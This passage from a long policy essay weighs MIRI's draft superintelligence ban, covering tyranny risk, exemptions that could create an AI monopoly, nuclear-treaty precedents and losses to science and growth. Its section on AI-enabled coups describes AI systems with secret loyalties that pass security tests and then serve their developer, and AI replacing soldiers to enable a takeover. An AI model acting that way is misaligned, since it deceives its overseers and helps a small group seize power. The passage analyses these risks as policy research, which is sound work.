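Scher and colleagues expect a private company to build superintelligence if nobody intervenes, perhaps with help from a government and with very little public oversight. If the system did what its makers wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. It might give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and little could stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would prevent this and give governments time to work out how to control such a system. Scher and colleagues also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance,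 controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear plants and restricts publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they briefly suggest shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

Their comparison is partly persuasive. A handful of people with an obedient superintelligence could do anything an inspectorate could do, and much more. But Scher and colleagues compare their treaty with the present race, and somebody who prefers milder regulation can reject both. The argument also applies only to a superintelligence that people can control, which MIRI doesn't expect present methods to produce. If nobody can control it, the case for the ban rests on preventing extinction, and the risk of tyranny is one of the ban's drawbacks. American surveillance isn't an entirely comforting precedent either, since it once included the phone-records programme.

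### Would people put up with it?

Scott Alexander expects the public to drop a ban once it interferes with their laptops, long before it becomes a world dictatorship. Americans did repeal Prohibition. But repeal depends on voters who can change the law, and V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half the world's countries as autocracies, according to 80,000 Hours. Voters also have to notice what is happening. The NSA's collection of phone records didn't stop anyone from making a call, and it went on for years without public protest. And if Alexander is right, the ban is safe partly because it wouldn't last, so it would fail people who want it to prevent superintelligence for decades.

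Advocates can also point out that no arms inspectorate has become a government. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has roughly 2,500 employees, less than a tenth of the number of officers in the New York City police. The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 500 staff. Both agencies depend on member states for money, and neither has troops, so they can't stay in a country that wants them out. North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002.

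MIRI's technical body would have powers that the IAEA lacks, such as ordering a pause in a training run. But it would have no army of its own, so it is unlikely to become a world dictatorship. A national government, which already has police, prisons and courts, could more plausibly use the ban as a pretext for repression at home. That would be terrible for its citizens, but other countries would remain outside its control, and the pressures Caplan describes would still apply.

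### The chance of drift and the chance of permanence

Even if a ban did lead to a totalitarian regime, the regime might fall. The risk of a permanent one is therefore a product of two chances:

chance of permanent tyranny = chance of drift into tyranny × chance that the tyranny is permanent.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has a 10% chance of producing a totalitarian regime. If 5% of such regimes became permanent, the overall risk of a permanent totalitarian regime would be 0.5%. If half of them did, it would be 5%. The record of security agencies can help estimate the chance that a ban produces such a regime, but not the chance that the regime becomes permanent, because no totalitarian regime has lasted even a century.

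A permanent regime would have to be far more durable than that record suggests. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average and has about one chance in 600 million of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk from 2% to about 0.07%. That would mean nearly eliminating foreign pressure, successors' doubts and rebellion, and continuing to do so under rulers who had never met the founders.

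Two published estimates of the risk are similar when compared over the same period. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% per century. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. Both figures are guesses, and neither measures how much a ban on superintelligence would add to the risk. On the podcast, Caplan says only that a world government would raise the risk of a crushing tyranny from "a really slight risk" to at least a medium one. He also thinks that creating such a government would probably take a third world war, which makes that route less likely.

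Ord counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, even if it eventually ends. If people could still recover afterwards, he calls it a dark age. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years but murdered about a quarter of the population, so an enforcing authority's drift toward totalitarianism would be dangerous even if the chance of it becoming permanent were small.

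A ban might even make a permanent totalitarian state less likely, provided the enforcers obey it themselves. 80,000 Hours thinks most, and possibly all, plausible routes to stable totalitarianism use advanced AI. A dictator could put an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, instruct it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death, and use error correction to keep those goals from changing. That would solve the succession problem, which Caplan considers the main weakness of such regimes. Without advanced AI, a tyranny that grew out of the ban would have to rely on human successors, who might lose faith in it as Stalin's and Mao's did.

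## Who would be exempt, and could the enforcer end up with a monopoly on AI?

A ban would make permanent tyranny harder only if the enforcers obeyed it too. They would have several reasons, some of them good, to ask for exceptions, but an exception for advanced AI could leave them with the only advanced AI in the world.

### Why enforcers would want exceptions

Inspectors would need help going through what they collect. In Bostrom's imagined surveillance system, cameras film everyone on Earth all day. Even if one officer could follow 100 feeds at once, watching eight billion people would take 80 million officers on duty at any hour, so he has AI sort the footage. That wouldn't by itself require breaking a ban, since existing models can do much of the sorting. The pressure to break it would come later, if underground developers improved their own AI and the inspectors could no longer keep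 up.

Testing is a stronger reason, because an authority that limits training needs to know how dangerous a model just above the limit would be, and the surest way to find out is to train one. Safety researchers have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has succeeded for years, but a method that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one. Once researchers had learned what they could from the permitted models, they would have a reasonable case for building a more capable one.

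The remaining stocks of smallpox virus show how long an exception for research can last. After the disease was eradicated, one American and one Russian laboratory kept the virus. In 1996 the World Health Organization's members recommended destroying it in June 1999, but they have kept postponing this, largely so that scientists can keep working on vaccines and drugs.

Armies and intelligence services would ask for exemptions on grounds of secrecy. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. After AI companies found weaknesses in encryption in 2026, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules that would let it see important findings first. Part of the NSA's job is breaking codes, so it would be restricting research it could use itself.

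An enforcer might also want to keep an advanced AI in reserve, to defend the world against a forbidden one if somebody broke the ban. Bostrom suggests that a global body in charge of abolishing nuclear weapons could likewise keep some "as a buffer against any breakout attempt". But if MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, one held by the enforcer would be as dangerous as one held by a violator. The reserve makes sense only to leaders who think they could control it, and those leaders also have the most reason to break the ban themselves.

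Exempt sites can leak, too. In Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear bombs, the government bans nuclear physics outside its own high-security laboratories. He expects careless or disgruntled employees there to leak the secret eventually.

### Openings in MIRI's draft

Under Article IV, the technical body may authorise training above the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for safety evaluations, and for anything else that its head, the Director-General, deems safe. The article sets no upper limit on these runs. The treaty presumes that any run above the general limit is an attempt to build superintelligence, unless the technical body has authorised it.

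The United States and China would control the Director-General, who would make these decisions. Their Executive Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her. An exception doesn't need a vote from either government, but either can veto it.

The Director-General can also immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, but Article III does not require it to make the rules stricter. In 30 days, a data center with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 260 times the draft's general limit. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would still both have to approve any large run in writing.

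So neither government could openly exempt itself without the other's consent. A secret exemption would be easier at a military or intelligence site, where the draft allows lighter inspection. Washington and Beijing could also exempt themselves jointly and build advanced AI together without anyone else's vote, because under Article XIV an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Other members can recommend changes, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is much harder to change, because an amendment needs a majority of all members and binds only the countries that ratify it.

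The two governments would also know more than everyone else. Article X obliges the technical body to give them all the information it receives, including other countries' chip registers and inspection results. Article XIII would give other members some protection, since it bars governments from using a model they didn't train unless the owner agrees. But the technical body could demand a copy of any finished model from a monitored training run. Countries outside the treaty would fare worst, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

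Scher and colleagues modelled the council on the IAEA's governing board, which has 35 members, but they prefer a small council because fewer governments would have to agree before the rules could adapt to new technology. They expect other powerful states to join it. Rivalry between the United States and China would probably prevent much collusion at first, but it would be a weaker safeguard if relations improved or if both governments came to see the treaty as a way to stay ahead of everyone else.

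The largest exception could come at the end of the ban. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it is a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. Until other developers were free to start, that project would have a legal monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. The draft leaves open who would run the project, where it would be based and who would control the system it built. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might first want to solve the problem of concentrated power, but leave the solution to them.

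### Unequal rules for nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security". The idea came from an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report proposed giving the authority all the world's uranium and thorium mines and oversight of all nuclear research.

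Baruch added penalties. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable home from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch's demand for "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators, which could include Nuremberg-style trials of individuals. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto a punishment. MIRI's draft gives two countries that veto, which makes the draft easier for them to sign and harder to enforce against them.

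The Baruch Plan failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up only once the controls were working. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and they distrusted an authority in which America and its allies would have a majority. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

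A ban on AI could run into the same dispute. MIRI's draft treaty lets companies keep using their existing models, which may include unreleased ones better than any their rivals have. The leading country would see this as a reasonable way to preserve useful services, but other countries might think the treaty took effect at the moment that best suited the leader.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), made unequal status official. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these states to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them, but they may keep their own. In return they promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but without a deadline, and more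 than 50 years later all five still have nuclear weapons. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, can never qualify under the treaty's definition, and in 1998 an adviser to its prime minister called the system "nuclear apartheid".

Most countries have nevertheless stayed in the NPT, so they will apparently tolerate an unequal treaty for decades if it also keeps the bomb away from their neighbours. But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have seemed largely unwilling to give up a privilege that has no expiry date. These five also deter one another, whereas an AI treaty that exempted a single project would leave that project without an equal to deter it.

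### One builder for the whole world

Some people have proposed a deliberate monopoly. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want a single international institution to do all advanced AI research while a moratorium stops everyone else. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, would give the job of protecting humanity to an AI. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes 12 possible futures, including a similar one with a "gatekeeper". Conn (2017) summarises them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*.

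| Proposal | Who has the advanced AI | What the enforcer may do | Limit on the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | An institution that many governments support | Train models above 10²⁴ FLOP and keep the research secret | Must prove its models safe before building stronger ones |
| AI Nanny | A mildly superhuman AI | Watch the whole world, command robots and block technologies that threaten its goals | Must hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
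| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence | Stop anyone from building another one | Interferes as little as it can |

MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models with provably safe designs, and would stop if it couldn't. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for curing cancer. If those went well, it would move on to general systems that could automate much of the economy, and the member states would share the gains.

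The institution's security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Its computers would have no internet connection, and scientists who revealed secrets could go to prison. Even researchers in member countries would see results only after vetting, because a method that improves small models could also make large ones dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues want "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Most members would thus give up the right to build advanced AI without seeing much of what their own institution was building.

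*Taking control* (2023) proposes that MAGIC also prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. The paper promises democratic oversight, but MAGIC would be helping to enforce a ban that protects its own monopoly. Its officials could come to see any serious competitor as a danger to the world, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether they were right.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that a big project can keep a secret. Although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak, it hid its purpose from the American public from 1942 until the war was ending. But Bostrom notes that spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. If MAGIC's secrecy worked the same way, citizens couldn't hold it to account, and a hostile state could still copy its work.

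Goertzel's AI Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would try to abolish disease and scarcity while people worked out how to create a good Singularity, his word for the upheaval that follows when machines far surpass human intelligence. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Goertzel admits that installing it would take a world government of sorts, or one party acting on its own. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would hold back the Singularity permanently.

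LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that stand in the way of a safe superintelligence. If so, humanity would have to solve those problems before it could build the machine meant to give it time to solve them. Goertzel replies that a nanny is much easier, because it wouldn't radically rewrite itself and its designers could write down its goals explicitly. He concedes that the task might be harder if its makers barely understood the design. He expected AI with explicit goals to come first, but today's leading systems are neural networks whose inner workings even their developers largely don't understand. By his own reasoning, a nanny now looks considerably harder to build than it did in 2011.

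The gatekeeper would intervene less in people's lives than the nanny, but it would be permanent. People would live with helpful robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and technological progress would stay blocked forever. Tegmark's list also includes "1984", in which a human surveillance state permanently blocks superintelligence. The two outcomes would involve similar stagnation, but the gatekeeper is much worse for someone who fears extinction, because creating it requires building a superintelligence, which the ban is meant to prevent.

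### Why a ban makes an exception more valuable

In an open race, a laboratory that is slightly ahead has to keep improving to stay ahead. Suppose that it leads its nearest rival by six months and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. The rival then needs about 1.7 times as much training compute to get the same result. The rival improves at the same speed, so this ratio stays at 1.7.

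Now suppose that a ban stops the rival completely but exempts the leader. After t years, the leader's advantage is

1.7 × gᵗ,

where g is the yearly improvement in its methods.

| Yearly improvement at the exempt laboratory | Advantage after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 | 410 | 100,000 |
| 1.7-fold | 3 | 24 | 340 |
| 1.2-fold | 2 | 4 | 11 |

For comparison, the draft's training limit and recent frontier runs differ by a factor of 100. Nobody knows how large an advantage would let one group overpower everyone else, and a real ban wouldn't stop rivals completely. But the table leaves out any extra chips that the exempt laboratory might get.

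A secret exempt project would also give its rivals little to copy. Gan estimated that copying from the leader might supply most of a follower's progress at the start of a pause, though nobody has measured this. Companies in a race release products that others can study and distil, and each company can use its own AI to defend itself against the others. Under a ban, everyone outside the exempt project would have to defend themselves with old models.

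### How few people a takeover might need

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

Coups have so far needed many helpers, and the helpers can refuse. In August 1991 the heads of the KGB and of the Soviet defence and interior ministries tried to take over the country. They failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and his colleagues fear that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, leaving nobody who could refuse.

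They also worry that a developer could build a system with a secret loyalty, one that passes its security tests and later acts on the developer's behalf. This would be a particular problem for an authority that relied on AI to sort its surveillance data, because the system could report everyone's violations except the developer's. Even AI without a secret loyalty could help a small group with exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

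An exemption would make exclusive access legal. David Luan said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model. An exempt project might therefore have few potential whistleblowers from the start, and fewer as AI took over more of the research. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the best systems with several independent groups and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. Governments couldn't follow the advice about suppliers if only one project were allowed to build the best systems.

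Many governments would supervise MAGIC, which is more oversight than a private company has, but its secrecy rules would let few of their officials understand its work.

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so all this is a forecast. It assumes AI that can do the work of a state's staff and still obeys orders. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, plotters who used one would lose control along with everyone else. The danger is greatest with systems short of superintelligence that can replace soldiers and officials but are still under human control. Enforcers would also find these systems the most useful.

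### The race and the ban without exceptions

A race could produce a monopoly even without a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect a race to leave perhaps one to ten people in control, and the warnings in *AI-Enabled Coups* also apply to private companies and ordinary governments. So an exempt project is worse than a race only if the race would leave several competitors able to restrain one another.

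Whether an AI race without a ban would end in a monopoly depends mainly on how much AI can speed up its own development. If a lead of a few months can grow until nobody can catch up, one competitor wins, probably under less supervision than an international project would have. If competitors stay close together, the race spreads power more widely than a ban with one exempt laboratory would, but it still carries the risk of extinction that the ban is supposed to remove.

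A ban without exceptions would avoid the monopoly, because nobody could legally build a stronger AI. MIRI's draft would come close to this if the technical body never authorised a general-purpose run above the limit. Scher and colleagues clearly intend the exceptions to be narrow, but future officials would interpret them.

A ban with no exemptions would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to work with old models even if violators had better ones. They couldn't test a model above the limit to see how dangerous it was, so a cautious authority would probably set the limit lower and restrict more harmless work. They would also have no advanced AI in reserve, so they would have to find and stop a secret project before it succeeded.

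Their position wouldn't be hopeless, since secret developers would lack money, chips and colleagues. If the treaty left existing chips in place, as MIRI's draft does, the United States and China would also have those chips in reserve. A single data center with 100,000 H100s could repeat a recent frontier training run in about 12 days. This reserve might discourage a smaller country from cheating, but it would also let either power abandon the ban quickly.

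A ban without exceptions would also be difficult to end. If humanity ever wants superintelligence, someone has to build the first one, and its builders may be the only people who have one for a while. Such a ban gives governments more time to decide who should build it and who should supervise them, but unless the ban is permanent, governments would eventually have to make an exception.

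## What would science and computing lose?

Until governments made that exception, people would go without whatever more advanced AI could have done for them. Some of the loss would come from delay. For example, a cure that AI might have found in 2035 might not arrive until 2060, though everybody would have it from then on. The ban could also slow economic growth, which would leave people a little further behind each year. If nobody ever lifted it, humanity might never get beyond a certain level of wealth and knowledge.

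### Benefits that arrive late

Many economic models imply that AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer, as Matthew Barnett points out in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. AI might also speed up cures for disease and ageing. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a fifty-year delay would mean 300 million preventable deaths. The tenth is only an illustration, but it shows why Barnett objects to arguments that treat people alive today as replaceable by later generations, since a cure doesn't help those who died before it arrived.

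In mathematics, AI is already producing major results, including the weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 while testing unreleased models. Under MIRI's draft treaty, mathematicians could keep using existing models but would lose their successors, along with any results that today's models can't prove. Medicine would probably lose less per year of delay than mathematics, because a computer can check a proof overnight, while even a well-designed drug still has to go through years of trials in patients.

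### What the draft freezes and what it spares

Several of the draft's restrictions would affect scientists outside AI. They cover better AI chips, better ways of making them and better methods for training general-purpose AI. The council could also limit chip production to replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft exempts AI research for particular purposes, such as medicine, materials science and climate modelling, unless the work advances general abilities. Scher and colleagues admit the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, but they hope its research ban will do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if it has to be fairly broad within the field.

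Specialised models are the easiest test of that hope. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so nobody would have had to report it. But biologists' models have since grown. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the draft's limit. Evo 2, which was trained on DNA from across the tree of life, took about twice as much. To train either model, biologists would have to ask for one of the draft's exceptions, which they could probably get.

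Science is harder to separate from AI when scientists use general models. Adapting an existing model to chemistry counts as further training, which the draft caps at 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach that in 28 hours. The separation is harder still in mathematics. Developers train general models on mathematical problems partly because a computer can mark the answers, and this seems to improve the models' reasoning in other subjects. An official could therefore reasonably see a better theorem prover as either a specialised tool or a step towards superintelligence.

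Inspectors would also monitor scientists' computers. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that its owner must declare. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, runs simulations ranging from reactors to exploding stars. It has more than 37,000 graphics processors that could also train AI. Its operators could continue their work under inspection. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to keep AI chips and other computers in separate buildings, though they say this isn't strictly necessary.

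To separate AI from other work, the technical body could require chips to calculate only at high precision. Companies usually train AI with numbers 8 or 16 bits long, while many physical simulations need 64. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 67 trillion in 64-bit, so a chip limited to 64-bit arithmetic would be poor for AI but still good for many physicists. But scientists have been moving to lower precision to save time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, switched its main model from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers in 2021. The rule would hurt the researchers who had moved furthest toward lower precision.

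A freeze on chips would affect the most people. Phone and laptop processors come from many of the same production lines as AI chips, so a ban on better ways of making AI chips would hold back phones and laptops too. If the price of computation would otherwise have halved every two and a half years, a ten-year freeze would leave scientists with a sixteenth of the computing power they could have bought, and a 25-year freeze with about a thousandth. The loss would be smaller if physical limits had slowed the fall in price anyway, as they might have.

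Halving the distance between grid points in a weather model takes about eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many points and the model has to advance in steps half as long. A thousandfold increase in computation would let forecasters go from a 9-kilometre grid to one of about 900 metres, fine enough to simulate individual storm clouds. But since 2025 the European centre has also run an AI forecasting model that needs far less computation than the conventional one, and the draft exempts such models. Forecasters might therefore lose less than researchers who have no such alternative, perhaps those simulating turbulence or the insides of stars.

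The treaty would restrict non-member countries' access to ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Members would need permission to sell them any processor made with a 28-nanometre process, which dates from about 2011, or a newer one.

### Half a percentage point

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for well over a century. If a ban cut that to 1.5%, income after n years, as a share of what it would have been, would be

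(1.015 ÷ 1.02)ⁿ.

After a century that is 0.61, a loss of 39%. The table gives the loss for other rates and periods.

| Growth under the ban, instead of 2% | Income after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 5% lower | 9% lower | 18% lower |
| 1.5% | 22% lower | 39% lower | 63% lower |
| 1.0% | 39% lower | 63% lower | 86% lower |

At 1.5%, people a century from now would still be 4.4 times as rich as today, instead of 7.2 times. They would be about 25 years behind where they would otherwise have been.

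Nobody has estimated how much a ban on superintelligence would slow growth, but past data suggest that half a percentage point a year is a fairly pessimistic guess. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013) that information technology added about 0.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 2004 to 2012. A ban would have to eliminate most of that contribution to slow growth by half a point, and the draft does not restrict ordinary software or existing AI.

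Barnett would say that 2% is the wrong comparison, because AI could make growth much faster than it has ever been. If AI would have raised growth to 4%, even a ban that left growth at 2% would make people 86% poorer after a century than they could have been. So the loss depends less on the damage to existing computing than on what AI short of superintelligence, or a superintelligence that people could control, would have added.

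### American stem cells

Embryonic stem cells come from early human embryos and can turn into any tissue in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing lines of these cells. Mouse cells had contaminated most of those lines, which made them nearly useless for treating patients. Researchers could still study new lines with private or state money, but anyone who also had a federal grant needed a separate laboratory for that work.

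Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what the policy did to research. They counted the later papers that cited a set of core papers published before the policy. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that biologists discovered at about the same time and that the policy didn't touch. American output on embryonic stem cells was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered from 2004 onward. Scientists at elite universities found other money and made up nearly all the lost ground. Papers written with foreign colleagues were affected less than purely American ones.

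Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect on American research between 2001 and 2010. The two results differ less than they seem to, since both studies found an early lag followed by a recovery. American scientists had contributed to 34% of the 1,847 embryonic stem cell papers that Vakili and colleagues counted, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. By 2007 American states were providing $250 million a year, and much of the work had moved to the few states that paid for it. Almost 30% of the American papers had a foreign co-author, usually from a country with looser rules.

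A worldwide ban is meant to close these escape routes, so countries with stricter laws are probably a better guide to its effects. Germany, Japan, Italy and others with tight restrictions produced 28% of the papers on other kinds of stem cells between 1999 and 2010, but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells, a share about 60% lower. Some of the gap may be due to what scientists there preferred to study, rather than to the laws.

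The same figures partly support Scher and colleagues. The strict countries kept their share of other stem-cell research, so the damage seems to have been mostly limited to the restricted field. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka, working in Japan, found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using an embryo. A restriction can push researchers towards a good substitute, but an AI ban would also restrict research into other routes to the same abilities.

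### Drugs in the strictest category

Drug laws have long restricted the material that researchers work with, as a ban on AI would. *Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* (Petranker, Anderson and Farb, 2020) reports that doctors and researchers gave LSD to more than 40,000 people between 1950 and 1965. In 1971, a United Nations convention put LSD and similar drugs in Schedule I, its most restrictive category.

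*The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a later review of how people feel in the days and weeks after taking psychedelics, shows how long the research stopped. It found seven suitable articles from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998, and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. These counts cover one narrow topic and have no comparison group, and stricter American rules on drug trials from 1962 also made such studies harder. Still, the 27-year gap is hard to explain without the drug laws.

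The psychiatrist David Nutt (2015) reports in *Illegal Drugs Laws* that a British licence for these drugs took about a year and cost around £5,000, and that only four hospitals had one. All of them could keep heroin, which was in a less restrictive category. His team found that the rules delayed a study by several years and made it about ten times as expensive. This is one group's experience, and its leader campaigns against the rules, so it may not be typical.

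Drug bans also disrupted research that had nothing to do with recreational use. Nutt's group was developing legal relatives of MDMA (ecstasy) to treat the involuntary movements that some people with Parkinson's disease develop. When shops began selling similar compounds, Parliament banned a group of compounds broad enough to include his, and the project stopped. In another study, even the cannabis placebo counted as a Schedule 1 drug, and its eight-week import licences kept expiring before the paperwork was finished. Nutt found no case of anyone diverting these drugs from a research laboratory, so the rules for scientists may not have prevented any harm.

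The draft treaty could go wrong in a similar way. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. A restriction can also prevent people from finding out that it was a mistake. Nutt, King and Nichols write in *Effects of Schedule I drug laws on neuroscience research and treatment innovation* that the UN listed LSD, psilocybin and MDMA on the assumption that they had no medical benefits, with no process for reviewing the decision. The draft treaty at least lets researchers request changes to its categories.

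Counting papers can't settle how much neuroscience lost to drug laws. In *Asymmetry in Psychoactive Research*, Lebrero-Tatay, Sebag and Ezquerra-Romano (2022) collected 956,703 publications on 15 drugs from 1960 to 2018 and found that legal substances and depressants accounted for 60% to 80% of them throughout. This is consistent with the law steering research, but far more people drink alcohol and coffee than take LSD, which is a good reason to study alcohol and caffeine more.

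### Reactors and coal smoke

Restricting a technology can harm people who have nothing to do with the field, as happened with nuclear power in Germany. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the country immediately shut down almost half of its nuclear plants. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on power stations to estimate how Germany would have generated its electricity without the shutdowns. They found that coal and imports had replaced most of the lost power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from about 1,100 deaths a year caused by air pollution.

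Those deaths don't appear in any count of nuclear research papers. Most of the harm from a ban on advanced AI might be just as indirect, with patients dying of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure. Nobody could identify those patients, and a government deciding whether to keep the ban could easily overlook them.

### Can a civilisation safely stand still?

Some economists think that growth may stop even without a ban. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones starts from the common assumption that growth comes from new ideas and that ideas come from people. Women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to keep the population steady. If the population keeps shrinking, so does the number of people having ideas, and growth gradually falls to zero.

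In the simplest version of the model, where income now grows at a rate g and population falls at a rate d, income eventually levels off at e^(g ÷ d) times its present value. With 2% growth and a population shrinking by 1% a year, that is 7.4 times. But ideas also seem to get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A version that allows for this gives

(1 + 3g ÷ d)^(1/3),

where the 3 reflects how quickly research gets harder. Income then less than doubles (1.9 times), and never rises again.

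Jones mentions that AI could prevent this by doing the research that the missing people would have done. A permanent ban might therefore remove one of the few ways off the plateau. A fifty-year ban would matter much less, because the UN expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, and more people in poorer countries could become researchers. Below-replacement birth rates today also don't mean that the population will shrink forever.

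Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slow progress can be dangerous in itself. Suppose that at our present stage of technology, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases give civilisation a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, and that later inventions will make it safe. The total risk is 18% if reaching safety takes 200 years, and 33% if it takes 400. A civilisation that stopped for good at the dangerous stage would almost certainly be destroyed in the end. Growth also makes people richer, and in the model richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

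The argument works for dangers that persist for as long as a civilisation stays at one level of technology. It works less well for a danger that comes from moving to the next level, an exception Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow for. If the danger of superintelligence comes from building it, building it sooner doesn't make it safer, and waiting may help if researchers use the time well. Someone who accepted both points would want fast progress in vaccines and pandemic detection and none towards superintelligence. The draft tries to allow roughly this, though its exemptions may not work.

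Scott Alexander has estimated a more than 50% chance that, without AI, humanity will be dead or in serious decline within a century. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied how regulation stalled nuclear power, considers this far too gloomy. He agrees that disease, weak growth and threats to democracy are real problems, but thinks people can keep working on them without advanced AI. He argues that progress continues in other fields when one stops, and is especially hopeful about fusion power and settling space. He suspects that people around San Francisco overrate software, much as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars.

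Heninger's examples are reassuring up to a point. Other industries could do without new reactors because they had coal and gas, but most fields use computers, and fusion researchers need a great many of them. His argument is strong for a ban that stops only the largest general-purpose models, but weaker for one that also stops chips from improving for fifty years, because that would slow other fields too.

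### What comes back when the ban ends

Lifting the ban would make the delayed benefits possible, though not for anyone who had died in the meantime. It could also end a plateau, unless the population had become too small to restart growth. Jones finds that even a well-governed society can get trapped if it waits too long to change course.

Growth could return to its old rate fairly soon, but a country that had fallen 39% behind would stay that far behind unless it grew faster than normal for a while. How quickly a field catches up seems to depend on what its researchers did during the restriction. American stem-cell research caught up in a few years because its scientists had kept working with other funding. Psychedelic research took decades to restart. Although most of the drugs stayed tightly controlled, the field has since grown quickly, as Pastuszak, Jakuszkowiak-Wojten and colleagues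 (2026) report in *A Molecule-Resolved Bibliometric Analysis of PubMed-Indexed Psychedelic Research (2015–2025)*.

Chipmakers would lose less skill than American reactor builders did, because their factories would still be making the old designs. But after a long ban, most of the engineers who had improved a chip would have retired, and their successors would have to learn how from old papers. AI developers might catch up much faster, since they could try decades of untested ideas on whatever chips existed. That would limit the economic loss, but it would also produce the sudden jump in AI abilities that makes lifting a ban dangerous.

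## Can a ban be enforced without concentrating so much power?

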